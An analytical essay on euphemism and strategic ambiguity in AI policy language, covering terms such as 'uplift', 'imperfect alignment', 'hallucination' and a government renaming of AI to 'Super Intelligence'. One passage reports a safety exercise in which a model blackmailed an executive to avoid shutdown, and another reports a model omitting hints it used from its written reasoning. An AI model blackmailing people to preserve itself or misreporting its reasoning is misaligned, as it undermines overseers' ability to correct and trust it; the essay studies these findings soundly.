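The psychologist Albert Bandura called this use of words "euphemistic labelling". It is one of eight mechanisms in his theory of moral disengagement, which tries to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can do harm without feeling guilty. Others include finding a worthy purpose for the act, passing responsibility to a superior and blaming the victim. In Bandura's account, people hold back from doing harm because they expect to disapprove of themselves, and that expectation depends on how they describe the act to themselves. Someone who thinks of an air raid as "servicing the target" may never expect to disapprove of it.

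Moral disengagement theory is about the people who do harm, and euphemistic labelling may be one of the mechanisms that depend less on the situation. *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* reports an experiment that varied the victim and the audience. The situation made little difference to euphemistic labelling. The largest gap between two situations was 0.21 in standardised units, compared with 0.74 for moral justification.

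Most experiments on euphemism concern onlookers instead. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) gave 1,906 Americans short statements about what somebody had done, in either an agreeable or a disagreeable version. For example, Emily worked "at a meat processing plant" or "at a slaughterhouse". In the first two of the four studies, participants rated how much they agreed with the action and said whether the statement was true, deceptive or a lie. In the third they judged the speaker, and in the fourth some also received factual details about the event.

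People judged the actions more favourably when they were described in the agreeable wording. They also considered both wordings largely truthful, and Walker and colleagues found that people rated speakers who used either one as more moral and trustworthy than liars. This is the most relevant finding for system cards, because a company risks its reputation much less by choosing the softer of two true descriptions of its model than by printing a false one that somebody could expose.

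The paired words in these studies were related in meaning but did not have to refer to the same thing. Many meat processing plants only cut and pack meat, so a reader who thinks better of Emily's job in that version may be picturing a different job. In the fourth study, the wording made less difference when participants knew more about what had happened, but it still made some. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from readers filling in missing facts, and a writer could prevent that part by supplying those facts.

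The participants also knew nothing about who was speaking, a limitation that Walker acknowledged in an interview for Kara-Yakoubian's *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (2021). Readers of a company's report do know who is speaking, but another experiment, in *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'*, suggests that they don't discount the company's wording enough. It tested six descriptions of ethical and unethical business practices, and euphemisms made the unethical ones seem more acceptable even to respondents who regarded firms as hypocritical. Most of the euphemisms also changed how willing people said they were to sign a petition for or against the practice.

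A euphemism can influence people's judgment even when they know what it means. In *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024), Stanley and Neck ran experiments on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants. Euphemistic labels made the offences seem less serious and reduced the wish to punish the offenders. The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants had to put the labels into plain words.

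*Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in Moscow that measured how much euphemisms soften judgements of wrongdoing. The 38 participants rated 40 short scenarios, each in three versions, from 0 (no violation) to 5 (severe). The average rating was 4.09 when a plain word described the wrongdoing, 3.61 when a euphemism did and 0.74 when nobody did anything wrong. Euphemisms reduced the gap between the ratings for wrongdoing and for innocent behaviour by about a seventh. Adjusting for the length, frequency and emotional tone of the words reduced the difference between plain words and euphemisms only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.43. People who enjoy hard thinking were no less affected than others, though 38 people are too few to settle that.

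This experiment shares the weakness of the slaughterhouse example. In one scenario, a doctor asks a blood donor about HIV, and the donor lies about it or conceals it, depending on the version. But a donor who refuses to answer has concealed something without lying. Participants also read every version of every scenario, so some may have noticed the contrast and let it affect their ratings.

None of this shows whether the soft word lowers the judgement or the harsh word raises it. Research on "torture" and "enhanced interrogation", which Ohio University (2019) describes, comes closest to an answer. In the last of five experiments, 1,223 people read about identical practices under one of four labels. "Torture" drew the most negative reactions, while "interrogation", "harsh interrogation" and "enhanced interrogation" had similar effects. The word "enhanced" apparently made very little difference.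 The phrase helped the officials who used it because it didn't contain the word "torture", and almost any substitute would have worked as well. Conservatives and liberals both showed the effect.

### A substitution test

These experiments suggest a way to test whether a term in a real document is a euphemism. An analyst can replace it with a plainer expression for the same thing and see whether readers judge the matter differently. If no such expression exists, the original term is necessary. If one exists but doesn't change readers' judgements, the original is harmless jargon. The term is a euphemism only if the plainer expression makes the matter look worse.

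Critics of euphemism often make the mistake of comparing a phrase with a plainer one that means something else. Cohn records that in 1984 the US State Department stopped using "killing" in its reports on human rights in allied countries and replaced it with "unlawful or arbitrary deprivation of life". But "killing" also covers a police officer shooting someone dead in self-defence, so the two expressions don't mean the same thing. The fair comparison is with "unlawful or arbitrary killing", which is shorter than the department's phrase and just as precise. It would probably also make the reports more uncomfortable to read, so the department's phrase still fails the test.

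The proper way to find out whether a swap changes people's judgement is to run an experiment. The answers for the expressions below are estimates based on the results of similar swaps.

#### "Uplift"

AI companies use "uplift" for the extra help that a model gives to someone trying to do harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, has a threshold called "CBRN uplift 1" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). "Help" is a plainer word but has a broader meaning. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with the model and what they could do without it, so a model that only repeats what is in every textbook can help people a lot without giving them any uplift. If 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task using a search engine, and 30 of another 100 complete it using a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, even if the model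 helped everyone in the second group.

"Added ability" could replace "uplift", and few specialists would judge a test result differently. For them, "uplift" is useful jargon. The word is suitable for a table of results but not for a press release, because outsiders may find it confusing. Its everyday meaning is cheerful, and it doesn't specify what is increasing. A journalist would probably be less worried by "the model provides some uplift to novices" than by "the model makes it somewhat easier for beginners to make a biological weapon".

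#### "Loss of control"

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commits the companies that sign it to having a safety framework and lists "loss of control" among the risks they must assess. It describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition is fairly plain, and it is hard to find a better term that is equally broad. "AI takeover" is more vivid but narrower, since people could lose control of a system that wasn't trying to take over.

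"Loss of control" covers both an agent that keeps running for an hour after someone tries to stop it and the permanent end of human authority. That breadth is useful in a list of risks, but in a particular warning the phrase can be a euphemism for the worst cases it covers. It can suggest a temporary problem, since a driver who loses control on ice usually gets it back. If a writer means that AI systems might overpower everyone and that nobody could reverse it, saying so directly would probably alarm readers more.

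#### "Residual risk"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) follows an international standard in defining residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment". If "remaining" replaces "residual", the phrase still refers to the same thing and its tone hardly changes, so "residual risk" isn't a euphemism by this test.

The term "residual risk" can still mislead. "Residual" makes many people think of a small residue, but safeguards that cut the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 9 leave a residual risk of 9 per cent. Printing both figures would fix this, while changing the word would not. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the makers of a high-risk system to reduce its overall residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". "Acceptable" matters far more here than "residual", because someone has to decide how much risk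 other people should bear.

#### "Pacing"

American defence papers use "pacing" for whatever sets the speed or the standard. The 2022 National Defense Strategy called China the "pacing challenge", meaning the country against which the United States measures its own forces. "Main military rival" is plainer and refers to much the same thing, but it sounds more hostile. The word "challenge" softens the official phrase by making a country sound like a problem to solve, while "pacing" only adds the idea of a standard.

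In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls its defence department, published an AI strategy with seven "Pace-Setting Projects", meaning priority projects with short deadlines. The label is promotional but hides nothing unpleasant, since the plainer description would change few people's opinion of the projects. One of them, Agent Network, openly covers AI support for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

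### "Imperfect alignment"

The strategy is a six-page memorandum in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

Hegseth doesn't explain what has to be aligned with what. AI researchers would take the phrase to mean that a system's behaviour doesn't fully match what people intend, but elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "align" for agreement between policies. If he means coordination between offices, the sentence is an ordinary remark about bureaucracy. The researchers' reading seems more likely because the subject is how quickly to put AI into use. Most of the criticism assumes that reading.

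On that reading, a plainer version would be "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risk that our AI systems will do things we don't want". This refers to the same thing but is noticeably harder to agree with. The word "imperfect" is a large part of the reason. Everything is imperfect, so accepting imperfection sounds mature. The word also suggests a small shortfall, though the sentence sets no limit on its size. Of the five expressions, this is the clearest euphemism.

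A critic could replace Hegseth's general phrase with "the risk that AI will kill the wrong people", which would be a fair description of one of the risks it covers but not of all of them. The strategy's instruction to put speed first applies to the project that includes the kill chain, but also to office work and a chatbot service for three million civilian and military staff, where a misbehaving system might lose a file or invent a regulation. The general phrase lets Hegseth state a single trade-off for systems with very different consequences. He could have avoided the problem by saying how much error the department would tolerate in each kind of system.

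The rest of the vocabulary refers openly to killing the enemy and is nothing like what Cohn heard in 1984. Hegseth wants "more lethal" forces and a project that turns intelligence "into weapons in hours not years". He softens only the ways the department's own systems might fail, and he gives the procedures meant to catch such failures harsher names than they need. He calls obstacles to fast deployment "blockers", a group that includes problems with testing, evaluation and certification, and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. "Blocker" is a dysphemism for a useful test but a fair name for a form that delays a software update by six months and protects nobody, and the memorandum gives no way to tell the two apart.

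Cohn reported that strategists dismissed their opponents as idealists and prided themselves on being hard-nosed. That contrast persists in the heading of Hegseth's section on responsible AI, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Cohn's question about the reference point also applies here. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department will measure success by how fast it adopts AI instead of by reliability or performance. Hegseth orders monthly reports on "deployment velocity", but he also asks for measures of each system's effect on the mission, so the objection goes too far. Neither measure would necessarily record a mistake that harmed a civilian. The phrase did not commit the government to a policy of speed regardless of the consequences. Michael Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads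 two White House directives issued in June 2026 as a turn towards caution, although both still aim to speed up the adoption of AI.

### Alarming words, vivid tests and present harms

People who object to euphemisms also use loaded terms. The neutron bomb is a small warhead that produces more radiation and somewhat less blast than others of the same yield. Officials called it an "enhanced radiation device", while opponents called it "the ultimate capitalist weapon" because it could kill people and leave property standing. By the substitution test, both expressions are further from neutral than "neutron bomb", and each would probably change what a reader thought of the weapon.

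Harsh wording affects judgement, at least among people without relevant training. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, participants read about harmful acts in plain or gruesome language and rated how wrong the acts were. Ordinary participants condemned the acts more strongly after gruesome descriptions, while judges and attorneys gave similar ratings either way. Perhaps legal training teaches people to look past the description to the act, or lawyers may read so many gruesome descriptions that they stop reacting, much as Cohn did with nuclear weapons. Similarly, AI safety specialists may be calm about a frightening sentence because they understand it or because they have read hundreds like it.

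Companies can profit from alarm as well as from reassurance. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon also implies that the model is very capable, which may interest customers and investors. Frightening language is therefore not always a sign of candour. The warning may still be true, and a company that kept quiet about a real danger would deserve more criticism than one that warned of it.

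Loaded language also brings social rewards. In a 2023 dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, Walker found that American partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's terms, such as "expand voting rights", more than speakers who described the same policy neutrally, and distrusted speakers who used the other side's terms. If the same is true of arguments about AI, a writer who replaces a favourite phrase with a neutral one may lose some of their allies' trust.

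The best-known example of AI safety researchers deliberately making a risk vivid is Anthropic's blackmail exercise of 2025. In an invented company, a model with access to email received messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In many runs, the model wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" and make the risk salient to those who had never thought about it (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026).

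Making a risk salient is close to what Entman meant by framing. But "blackmail" isn't a dysphemism by the substitution test. Threatening to expose an affair unless the victim cooperates is blackmail, and any accurate paraphrase sounds nearly as bad. The scenario made the result vivid. If the researchers had tested whether a model would disobey a shutdown instruction in dull accounting software, hardly anyone outside the field would have heard about it. The substitution test can't detect emphasis that comes from the choice of what to test, because it only compares words.

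Whether the exercise was fair depends on what the audience learned along with the result. Engineers also stage crash tests partly for their effect on viewers, and nobody minds, because viewers know that the car was towed into a wall. A policymaker who hears only that a model resorted to blackmail may think that it happened at a real company. If the policymaker also hears that the company was fictional and that the researchers arranged the emails to make blackmail tempting, they have learned something true about what such a model can do. The remark is one person's account of the purpose, and the exercise could also have had scientific aims.

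Critics often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Gina Helfrich made a version of this argument against the term "frontier AI". Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about extinction talk in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of harm today or as a benefit, and then said how much various risks concerned them.

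The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about these present harms than about extinction. Worrying more about one danger apparently doesn't make people worry less about another.

This is good evidence against the claim that extinction headlines crowd present harms out of readers' minds. But the complaint can also be about institutions, and the experiments provide less evidence about them. Parliamentary committees have limited hearings and research funders have limited budgets, so time or money spent on one risk may not be available for another, even if every member of the public worries about both. Testing this would require records of what committees discussed and what funders funded, before and after talk of extinction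 became common.

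## Terms with two meanings, and names changed by decree

A euphemism replaces a plainer word, which a critic can look for. That doesn't work for "reasoning" or "alignment", ordinary words to which AI researchers have given narrower technical meanings. A writer who uses one of them can let the public assume the ordinary meaning, then cite the technical one when someone objects. Governments sometimes change terms more directly, by ordering their officials to use a new name.

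### Innocent and strategic ambiguity

Linguists call a word polysemous if it has several related meanings. "Newspaper", for example, can mean a printed copy or the company that publishes it, and people rarely confuse the two. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls this everyday flexibility innocent polysemy. Polysemy becomes strategic when a speaker conveys different senses to different audiences, or conveys several senses to one audience while remaining able to deny one of them. Strategic polysemy can be harmless, since every pun depends on it.

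The account of deniability comes from philosophical work on insinuation, which separates what listeners come to believe from what the speaker is officially committed to. When George W. Bush cited *Dred Scott* as a wrong Supreme Court decision, he hinted that he would be willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned. He hadn't said so, and he could tell anyone who accused him of it that he was talking about slavery.

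LaCroix and colleagues coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a practice they find in AI. A speaker uses a technically redefined term in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while keeping the technical meaning to fall back on. Suppose a company advertises software that "understands your contracts". A customer relies on it, misses a penalty clause and complains. The company replies that "understands" refers to the software's score on a reading test.

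On this account, glosslighting can arise without anyone at the company intending to deceive, when a term has two senses, audiences interpret it differently, and institutions reward the more exciting interpretation. A researcher may sincerely mean the narrow sense while the press office, the journalist and the investor all pass on the broad one. LaCroix and colleagues base responsibility on foreseeability rather than intent. Someone who borrows a familiar word instead of coining a new one has made a choice, and if the public is almost certain to misread the word, a footnote or scare quotes don't cancel the effect.

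Dropping intent makes the charge of glosslighting easier to prove, but it also changes what the charge means. The paper defines strategic polysemy in one place by what the speaker intends to communicate, and says in another that conscious intent to deceive is unnecessary. Yet "strategic" ordinarily means planned, and most people think of gaslighting as deliberate cruelty. The paper notes that philosophers and psychologists generally accept unintentional gaslighting, but that is a specialist sense too. The term "glosslighting" therefore fits its own definition, because someone who hears that a laboratory is glosslighting the public will probably conclude that somebody there is lying, and the critic can always reply that the definition doesn't require it.

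### Wishful mnemonics and the motte-and-bailey

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" because the programmer was assuming what he was supposed to show. McDermott suggested naming the part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some understanding. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program whose name, he wrote, had caused a lot of needless excitement.

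McDermott thought the programmer was the person most at risk of being misled, which is a more charitable worry than the one about advertisers. It also provides a usable test, which is to remove the flattering name and see how much evidence is left; in 1976 there was often very little.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this retreat to the use of a motte-and-bailey castle in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The castle's occupants lived in a pleasant, productive courtyard (the bailey) that was hard to defend, and ran to a cramped tower on a mound (the motte) when attackers came. Similarly, Shackel's arguers make a bold claim until somebody challenges it, defend a more modest one, and return to the bold one when the challenger leaves.

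When a term has two meanings, an arguer can retreat from a bold claim to a modest one without changing the wording. "Our model is aligned" can be the bold claim in a speech and the modest one in a technical appendix. But accusing someone of this retreat requires evidence that the same person, or at least the same organisation, has made both claims. If an excitable investor says that a model thinks like a person, and a cautious engineer elsewhere says that "thinking" is just the name of a setting, they disagree, but neither has retreated.

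### "Hallucination", "reasoning" and "alignment"

| | Technical sense | Everyday sense | What a lay reader may infer | How a speaker can retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Fluent output that is false or has no basis in the source | Perceiving something that isn't there | The system perceives things and is having a bad spell | "It's only our name for a type of error" |
| Reasoning | Writing intermediate steps before giving an answer | Working out a conclusion from reasons | The system thought it through, and the steps show why it answered as it did | "We mean that the steps improve its scores" |
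| Alignment | Training and testing a model against some measure of intended behaviour | Agreement with someone's values or aims | The model has good values and deserves trust | "We mean that it did better on our tests" |

"Hallucination" has had several technical meanings. According to LaCroix and colleagues, researchers in text processing used it in 1982 for complete misreadings that a system produced with no sign of error, which they considered worse than no output. In image processing, by contrast, a hallucination was something useful, such as detail that a program added to a picture of a face. The modern use is close to that of 1982, except that people now tend to treat the errors as exceptional or fixable.

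The word "hallucination" has also become hard to argue with. People accept "language models hallucinate" without comment, while anyone who says that they don't has to explain at length what they are denying. The word is a strange example of hype, because it names a defect and appears in headlines about products getting worse, and a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to choose a symptom of psychosis. A more plausible complaint is that the word implies a mind that is normally in touch with reality, when the same process produces both the true answers and the false ones.

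"Reasoning" fits the charge better. In the paper that popularised "chain of thought", Jason Wei and colleagues had models write out intermediate steps before the answer. In the text, they left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". But the title, which far more people have read, includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", with no quotation marks around "reasoning". Of LaCroix and colleagues' examples, this one comes closest to showing the bold claim and the modest one in the same document.

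The technical sense of "alignment" is itself unsettled. *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa 2026), a philosopher's critique of AI safety research, quotes one paper that defines misalignment as a conflict between a model's goals and those of whoever deploys it, and a survey that defines alignment as behaving in line with human intentions and values. A model that writes fraudulent emails for a fraudster who deployed it could be aligned by the first definition and misaligned by the second. In practice, as Costa points out, developers often call a model aligned when its answers are helpful, honest and harmless by criteria that the companies set themselves. A lay reader who asks what "aligned" means may therefore get a different answer from each expert, and the word doesn't specify whom the model is supposed to be aligned with.

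LaCroix and colleagues add that when older systems did something unexpected, programmers called it a bug, and they see the new term as part of a shift from debugging software before release to managing it afterwards. That is partly right, but the new term is also an improvement. The word "bug" implies a faulty line of code that a programmer can find and correct, and trained models don't usually have one.

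### When the ordinary word is the best one

Critics of these terms should offer replacements, but the replacements are often worse. "Stochastic error", as a replacement for "hallucination", would also cover wrong sums and spelling mistakes, and a lawyer who read it wouldn't know to check whether the cited cases exist. "Fabrication" would make that risk clear, but it suggests intent even more strongly. Most people take "hallucination" to mean that the system sometimes makes things up and sounds sure of them, which is correct as advice on how to use it.

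"Agent" is another of the paper's examples. In philosophy an agent is an autonomous being that deliberates and may bear moral responsibility, but LaCroix and colleagues say that an "agentic" system is just a program that calls a language model in a loop. They grant that the word has a long and legitimate history in computer science. In everyday use, an agent is also someone who acts for other people, as a travel agent does when booking their flights. Software that books flights for people is an agent in this sense, whether or not it calls a language model in a loop.

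Some of the technical senses have also moved closer to the everyday ones because the systems improved. Wei and colleagues worked largely with school arithmetic and simple puzzles. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and later models have gone well beyond competition problems. If we apply McDermott's test and call the process G0034, there is still a great deal of evidence that it is reasoning. A person who produced those proofs would be reasoning by anyone's standard, and "intermediate text generation" leaves out the most important fact about the text, that it leads to correct answers.

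However, the word "reasoning" also leads people to assume that the displayed steps are the reasons for the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by putting hints in questions and looking at cases where a model had used the hint. One of the company's own models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. So "reasoning" can be a fair word for what a system achieves even if it misleads readers about what the written steps reveal.

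The charge is also very broad. The list of suspect terms includes "language model", "bias" and "planning", and so covers much of the field's vocabulary. LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences normally begin with everyday words and sharpen them, and that shared metaphors can be productive. Research on animal learning gave computer scientists the idea of "reward", and their algorithms later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine cells do. LaCroix and colleagues object to what happens when such words are used outside research. But they support this objection mainly with headlines and argument rather than evidence of what readers understood, although other researchers have run experiments on human-like wording.

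They overreach most when they turn to forecasts. They argue that loaded terms support both the utopian and the catastrophic stories about superintelligence, and that both serve to generate hype "for the accumulation of capital". Some people who warn of catastrophe do sell AI, but others want the companies closed. More importantly, a forecast can be right even if the person making it uses "agent" and "goal" loosely. To show that it is wrong, a critic has to restate it in plainer words and find the mistake there.

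### "Safety" and "responsible scaling"

The word "safety" can name a subject or describe something as safe. A food safety inspector may work in filthy kitchens, and nobody takes the job title to mean that the kitchens are clean. "Safety research" and "safety test" also use the word to name a subject. "AI safety company" is less clear, because it could mean a company that studies safety or a company that is safe. Anthropic has described itself as an AI safety and research company, and Costa sets this description beside the contract it signed with the US Department of Defense in June 2025. Readers who took "safety" to mean that the company is safe might not have expected it to supply the military, while those who took it as the subject the company studies would have had no particular expectation either way.

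Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, whom Costa quotes, would define AI safety as preventing or mitigating harm from AI systems. They complain that researchers often treat work on biased algorithms, misinformation or concentrated power as marginal to the field. They trace this narrower sense to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and others. The paper focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from mistakes in designing or training a system.

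The 2016 paper was open about its restricted scope. It acknowledged that privacy, fairness, and economic and military effects mattered too, and said that it addressed another class of problem. But a minister or customer who has never seen the definition may later hear that a product has passed its "safety" tests and assume that they covered everything the definition excluded. A company can easily prevent this by saying "tests for help with biological weapons" when that is what it tested.

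"Responsible scaling" is harder to defend, because "responsible" is a word of approval and doesn't name a subject. Scaling means training models with more computing power and data. Anthropic titled its first safety framework, published in September 2023, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A month later Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, argued that such policies gave a misleadingly rosy picture of the danger and were easy to oversell. The name presupposes that somebody can scale responsibly now, which opponents of scaling deny. Some critics preferred a drier label, such as "voluntary safety commitments".

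Defenders mostly answered by pointing to what the policies contained. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right* that a policy with stated conditions for stopping and restarting was more practical than a general call for a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had funded much AI safety work, agreed with the critics that the world wasn't ready for much more powerful AI, but defended the policies as a compromise that people with very different views could support. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, thought the policies could reduce risk considerably but that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation.

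These are reasonable answers to the charge that the policies were worthless, but they don't address the objection to the name. "Conditional scaling policy" would have described the same document better, since the conditions were what its defenders were proud of. Other names were available, as OpenAI called its version a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind chose Frontier Safety Framework. A company can also rewrite the conditions and keep the title, so a defence of the 2023 policy doesn't automatically apply to later versions.

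In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson used the term "persuasive definition" for changing what a word refers to while keeping the praise attached to it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary whose memorandum accepted "imperfect alignment", said that responsible AI means AI that understands that the department's mission "is warfighting". In most policy documents, "responsible AI" had meant something closer to careful testing and human oversight. By redefining the phrase instead of saying he wanted less of these, Hegseth could change the policy and still be in favour of responsible AI.

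### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that did roughly the reverse, changing the praise in the term but not what it refers to. Executive departments and agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. They must also not "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the rule applies, according to the text in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

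Schwartz (2026), in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, reports that Trump had tried the name out a week earlier at the United Nations, where he complained that the word "artificial" "makes intelligence fake". "Artificial" also has two meanings: fake, as in an artificial smile, and made by people, as in artificial light. The founders of the field meant the second, but Trump was objecting to the first. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" got 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. This poll was the only consultation that Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, could find leading up to the order.

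The order itself gives a more careful reason. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's argument that today's most advanced systems far exceed what anyone envisioned when "artificial intelligence" came into use, and do much more than imitate human intelligence. That is a fair point about the most advanced systems, but the order applies the new name to many others. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already counts as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. That includes spam filters and the software that suggests what film to watch next.

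In the industry, superintelligence generally means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The new official term therefore has a rich sense that impresses people and a modest legal sense that officials can cite if anyone objects. LaCroix and colleagues describe this same structure, although the order does state the modest sense explicitly. The old name, "artificial intelligence", was also partly promotional. John McCarthy coined it in 1955 to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop and to distinguish his approach from cybernetics, a rival programme.

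The law hasn't changed. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording and cover the same technologies as before. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, which only Congress can enact. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, warns compliance staff that organisations may meanwhile have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some documents and perhaps not in others.

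Compliance has been uneven, but the order set no deadline, so a page that still says "AI" doesn't necessarily violate it. On 2 October the government site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". When Inside the Suits checked again on 29 October, the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The White House menu said "Lead the World in SI" but still had a link labelled "AI.Gov". By early December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying, but a State Department page that called one programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

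Others have refused to use the new name, including Governor Gavin Newsom, who ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

The new terms are sometimes applied to older policies. The White House's fact sheet for the order mentions a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the name existed, and the previous administration's "SI policies". Anyone who searches for those documents under these names won't find the originals.

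The more serious harm is to the word "superintelligence", which people need for the hypothetical systems. In the week that Giella's article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In the industry's sense of the word, his ban would stop companies from building something far beyond human ability, but in the order's sense it would also cover spam filters. Congressman Ted Lieu has said that Congress will keep "SI" for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. That would preserve the distinction in law but leave the two branches of government using one term for different things.

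Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing doesn't establish that the administration wanted to blunt such proposals. The new name may not help with that anyway, because people who campaign against superintelligence have spent years warning the public about that word. Trump himself said in December that it "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

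The linguist Tony Thorne asked ChatGPT which name it preferred. It answered "AI", and its stated reason was that the new term can make a prediction sound like a description of something that already exists. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, Thorne (2026) asks whether labels for technology should depend on consensus or decree. In this case a decree can settle which term officials write, but it has little power over what the rest of the country understands by that term.

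### Two institutes and a department

Other recent name changes came with varying amounts of real change. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse. Yet Kyle said in the same announcement that its work wouldn't change, and it largely didn't. "Security" suggests protection against an attacker, so it poorly describes research on systems that go wrong by themselves. The institute continued that research, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

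The new name mainly showed what the institute would not do. "Safety" had come to include biased hiring software and offensive speech, and the government wanted to drop those associations. The politicians who dropped the word seem to have thought it covered too much, the opposite of the complaint from critics of its narrow technical sense.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept the jobs of testing models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and making voluntary agreements with companies. But the department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that regulation introduced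 in the name of national security would no longer limit innovators. The new name reflected a change of policy, so anyone who objects to the name should object to the policy instead. Keeping the old name while issuing the same instructions would have left the public worse informed.

The Department of War is close to the opposite case. Trump's order of September 2025 made it a secondary title for the Department of Defense, whose legal name only Congress can change. The order gave the department no new powers or money. Trump chose the name because he thought it sounded stronger, which shows that a blunt name can be as promotional as a soft one. Supporters can say that it removed a euphemism, because the armed forces do fight wars and the country had a War Department until 1947, but "war" isn't just a plainer word for "defence", since much of the department's work is meant to prevent wars.

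### Taboo your words

Arguments over what a word really means seldom make progress. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, recommended borrowing a rule from the party game Taboo, in which players have to describe something without using its name or the most obvious related words. Suppose two people disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it. If they stop using the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate, the other says that it causes no experience of hearing, and they find that they agree.

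Take the invented sentence "Our new model is more aligned than the last one." The company has to rewrite it without "aligned" or "alignment", and without close substitutes such as "safe", "trustworthy" or "shares our values". It might mean any of these:

- "People who compared answers from both models preferred the new model's answers 61 per cent of the time."
- "In 1,000 simulated office tasks, the new model broke an explicit instruction in 12, compared with 30 for the last one."
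- "The new model is less likely to help its owner cheat the public."

Each of these could be true while the others are false. For example, people often prefer answers that flatter them, and a model that never breaks an instruction might help its owner cheat other people. The second version also prompts questions that "more aligned" doesn't, such as who wrote the tasks, whether they resembled real work and whether the model could tell it was being tested.

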